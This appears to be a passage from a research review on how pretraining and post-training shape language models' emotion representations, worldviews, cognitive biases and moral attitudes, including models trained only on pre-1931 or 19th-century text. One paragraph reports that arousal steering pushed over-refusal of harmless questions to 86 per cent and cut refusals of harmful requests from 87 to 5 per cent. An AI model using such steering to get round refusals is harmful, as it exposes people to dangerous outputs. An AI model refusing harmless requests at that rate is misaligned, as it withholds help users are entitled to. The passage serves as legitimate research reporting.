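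Plotted on these directions, the emotions formed a rough circle, with joy and gratitude opposite sadness and grief. The predictions correlated with the models' ratings at 0.96 or 0.97 for valence and 0.79 to 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a formula with several adjustable weights can fit 27 emotions closely. In a fairer test on 44,728 English words, the words' positions in Llama correlated with people's ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that a word's intensity depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

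Other studies have found similar arrangements. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a match with valence and arousal. It adds that the arrangement is curved but straight directions approximate it well, which helps explain why steering along a straight line works. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found an arrangement of emotions that carried over to eight text datasets in five languages. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic researchers found a similar circle in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026, so it isn't limited to small open models.

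Steering along the valence direction changed the tone of what the models wrote. Sun and colleagues gave the models 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and another program rated the valence of the answers from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasantness raised the rating by up to 0.75 points, and steering the other way lowered it by up to 0.73.

Steering along the arousal direction also changed how often the models refused to answer. Lowering arousal raised refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 8 to 86 per cent on one test. Raising arousal reduced refusals of harmful requests from 87 to 5 per cent. Steering along random directions had no consistent effect.

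Sun and colleagues propose that the words themselves cause these results. Refusals typically contain words such as "sorry" and "can't", while willing answers contain words such as "sure" and "here". The two groups lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane, so steering towards one part makes the words there more probable, and the rest of the answer follows from them. This explanation doesn't require a model to be calm or excited.

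If this explanation is right, both stages of training contribute to the effect. A model presumably learns the emotional tone of "sorry" from pretraining, since people use the word in similar ways everywhere. It learns to begin refusals with the word mainly from post-training. But Sun and colleagues tested only finished assistants, so their experiments can't separate the effects of the two stages.

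### Beliefs about the world before and after post-training

A base model and its post-trained version start from the same weights, so comparing them can show what post-training changed. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, did this with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's most general beliefs about the world. It has 18 items, each scored from 0 to 5, and 5,171 adults had already answered it:

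| Scale | What a high score means | Human average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The world is good overall | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Safe | It is safe and cooperative, not dangerous | 2.88 | 0.91 |
| Enticing | It is abundant and worth exploring, not dull | 3.83 | 0.77 |
| Alive | It is animate and has intentions, not mechanical | 3.01 | 1.15 |

Eight assistants from six companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged lower scores than people on all four scales. The gap was largest for Alive and smallest for Enticing. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and slightly below it on Enticing. The post-trained version scored below the human range on Good, Safe and Alive, and about the same as the base model on Enticing.

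Lopez-Sola and colleagues conclude that the base model reflects the outlook of human text and that post-training seems to make that outlook more negative. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than for the second. A model that answered at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is within one standard deviation of the human average on Safe and Alive and just outside it on Good. The base model could therefore look fairly human on those three scales without having absorbed any outlook, and its answers varied more between runs than the post-trained model's. Random answers can't explain the post-trained model's scores, which fell below the human range.

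The falls in Good, Safe and Alive are also not independent, because Good shares items with the other two scales. The Good score uses 15 of the 18 items, including all the items for Safe and Enticing and two of the five for Alive. Enticing hardly changed, so the fall in Good mostly repeats the falls in Safe and Alive.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm in users' requests may lead it to represent the world as less safe. They cite *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, which found that removing the internal direction for refusal moved smaller models' survey answers closer to people's. This explanation fits the results for Safe better than those for Alive. Training an assistant to give factual answers could also make it less likely to agree that the world has intentions.

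The comparison is also limited to one pair of models, which received the questions in different formats because a base model can't take part in a normal chat. The human sample was self-selected and mostly American, so it poorly represents the people who wrote the training text.

The prompt can also change the answers. In a second survey, on 42 wider questions about human nature, knowledge and society, all eight assistants favoured harmony with nature. When told "You are a tax accountant", they gave more human-centred answers about the living world. GPT-4's verdicts on animals had also depended on the prompt.

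Comparing a model before and after post-training can show that post-training changed a behaviour, provided the format of the questions doesn't explain the difference. It can't show that unchanged behaviour came from human text, because the two versions share a design as well as the text they learned from.

### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both pretraining and finetuning to find out where models get cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The researchers tested for it by asking a model how much of something to allocate, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. The bias score is the difference between the two answers,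 scaled to run from −1 to 1. It is positive when the model errs in the same direction as people and negative when it errs in the opposite direction.

Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had fine-tuned OLMo on a collection of instructions and answers called Tulu-2, and T5 on one called Flan. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in the resulting twelve models. Models that shared a collection should have similar scores if the biases came from fine-tuning, while models that shared a pretrained origin should have similar scores if the biases came from pretraining.

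Pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and measured the distances between models. Models with the same pretrained origin were on average 1.18 apart, about 11 per cent closer than models with different origins, which were 1.33 apart. Models that shared fine-tuning data were only about 4 per cent closer, and models grouped at random were about 1 per cent closer. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

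Pretraining therefore had the larger influence of the two, but 11 per cent is a small difference, and most of the variation between the models has some other cause. Chance accounts for part of it, since changing only the random settings shifted some biases considerably.

Two of the 32 biases complicate the conclusion. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes over better gambles. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table gives the scores of the original models before and after fine-tuning:

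| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Itzhak and colleagues found little or no bias in the base OLMo and T5 models. After fine-tuning, OLMo had negative bias scores and T5 had positive ones, and this remained true of most versions when the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning data. The pretrained model thus determined the direction of the bias. The researchers explain this by a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and fine-tuning brings out, but they didn't look for it in the models' internal representations.

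The negative scores also show that pretraining on human text doesn't always produce a human bias. OLMo and T5 both learned from people's writing, yet fine-tuned OLMo erred in the opposite direction from people on both tests. The two models differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the exchange can show that a bias depends on the pretrained model, but not that it came from the text. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train the same model on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

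Their result doesn't contradict the finding about Llama's view of the world. Their fine-tuning used only instructions and answers, while Llama's post-training also used human preferences and safety training. They also trained only a relatively small set of added weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. On a knowledge test, this method achieved at least 85 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but it may have left more of the pretrained model's behaviour in place.

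### Models that have read only old text

Itzhak and colleagues could not afford to train models from scratch on different text. Several groups have since done so, using the usual training method but only text written before a given year.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and GPT-5.5 twelve unfinished moral judgements adapted from old opinion polls, on subjects including contraception, the death penalty, married women's paid work and same-sex relations. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called hitting a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse" and interracial marriage "unsuccessful,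 because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The two models' disagreement on ten out of twelve subjects overstates how far they differ in general. Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, and drew four of them from a list of questions on which public opinion had changed greatly. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early answers, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. Talkie gave mixed answers on euthanasia and on hitting children, and the published verdicts usually report its more frequent answer.

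Old polls provide little evidence either way about how well talkie represents the public of its time. On the eight judgements based on Gallup polls, its verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll five times, while guessing would match about four times. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, and opinion may have changed between 1930 and when they were taken.

Talkie and GPT-5.5 also differ in size, design and post-training, so their disagreement can't be attributed to the text alone. The talkie team has released a closer match, *talkie-web-13b-base*, which has the same design as talkie and was trained on the same amount of text, taken from the modern web. Levine and colleagues compared the two talkie models on language, arithmetic and general knowledge. Yakura and colleagues recommend a comparison with such a model as a next step for their own work. If the two models gave opposite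 moral verdicts, the difference would have to come from their training text. It might still reflect the kind of text as well as its date, because web pages differ from books and court cases in more than age, and scanned pages contain errors. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on raw scanned text was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed.

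*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes three small models whose prejudices can't come from post-training. Kocur trained them, at sizes from 47 to 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. They have had no post-training, so they can only continue a text, and no modern rater or company instruction has shaped them. They still reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. These must come from the old text, apart from any that came from modern text that slipped into the training data.

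Library dates are unreliable, so to keep modern text out, Kocur used a program to search the documents for words such as "gestapo" and for modern copyright notices. Kocur tested the search terms against real usage, since some words that look modern were already in print, and scanning errors can turn 1289 into 1989. Kocur estimates that later text from one of the two sources, a library of transcribed literary works, makes up at most 0.38 per cent of the whole collection. The models also behave as if they had not learned later vocabulary. In the largest model, words from after 1918 take about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode than words from the period. Each extra bit halves the probability, so on average the model gives each letter of a newer word roughly a ninth of the probability it gives each letter of a period word.

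Modern text is harder to exclude from larger collections. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War.

Post-training can also bring modern assumptions back. To make talkie conversational, Levine and colleagues first used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers. They acknowledge that this inevitably gave talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version answered in lists like those on websites after this process. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem with a model trained on English from 1700 to 1913. The answers in their post-training data came from the period, and apart from common function words, each could contain only words from the old passage it was based on, though Claude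 helped write some of the questions.

The old collections represent some people much better than others. Books from Harvard's library make up 98 per cent of the text in Luo and colleagues' collection. Kocur's leaves out the newspapers in Poland's national library, which weren't freely available when it was compiled. A model meant to represent 1913 therefore learns only from what people published, libraries kept and someone later scanned. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models can answer as a writer from a given period would, cautions that modelling old texts may not reproduce the minds of the people who wrote them.

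Even so, these models are some of the best evidence for the inheritance view's causal claim. The pattern also appears outside European languages, as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Supporters of the convergence view can reply that their claim is about large, capable models, while these are small by current standards. They can also say that moral attitudes aren't facts about the world on which models should converge.

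Models with a series of cut-off years would allow a more precise test. Kocur mentions one such family, Ranke-4B, whose training data ends at different years between 1913 and 1946. Researchers could give all the models the same moral questions and check whether the verdicts change as the cut-off gets later. Because the models are the same size and were trained the same way, a steady change would be hard to explain by anything other than the text.

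Old text can't provide the same test for assumptions that all writers share. People in 1850 had the same kind of eyes as people today, so a model trained on their writing would presumably arrange colour names in the same circle.
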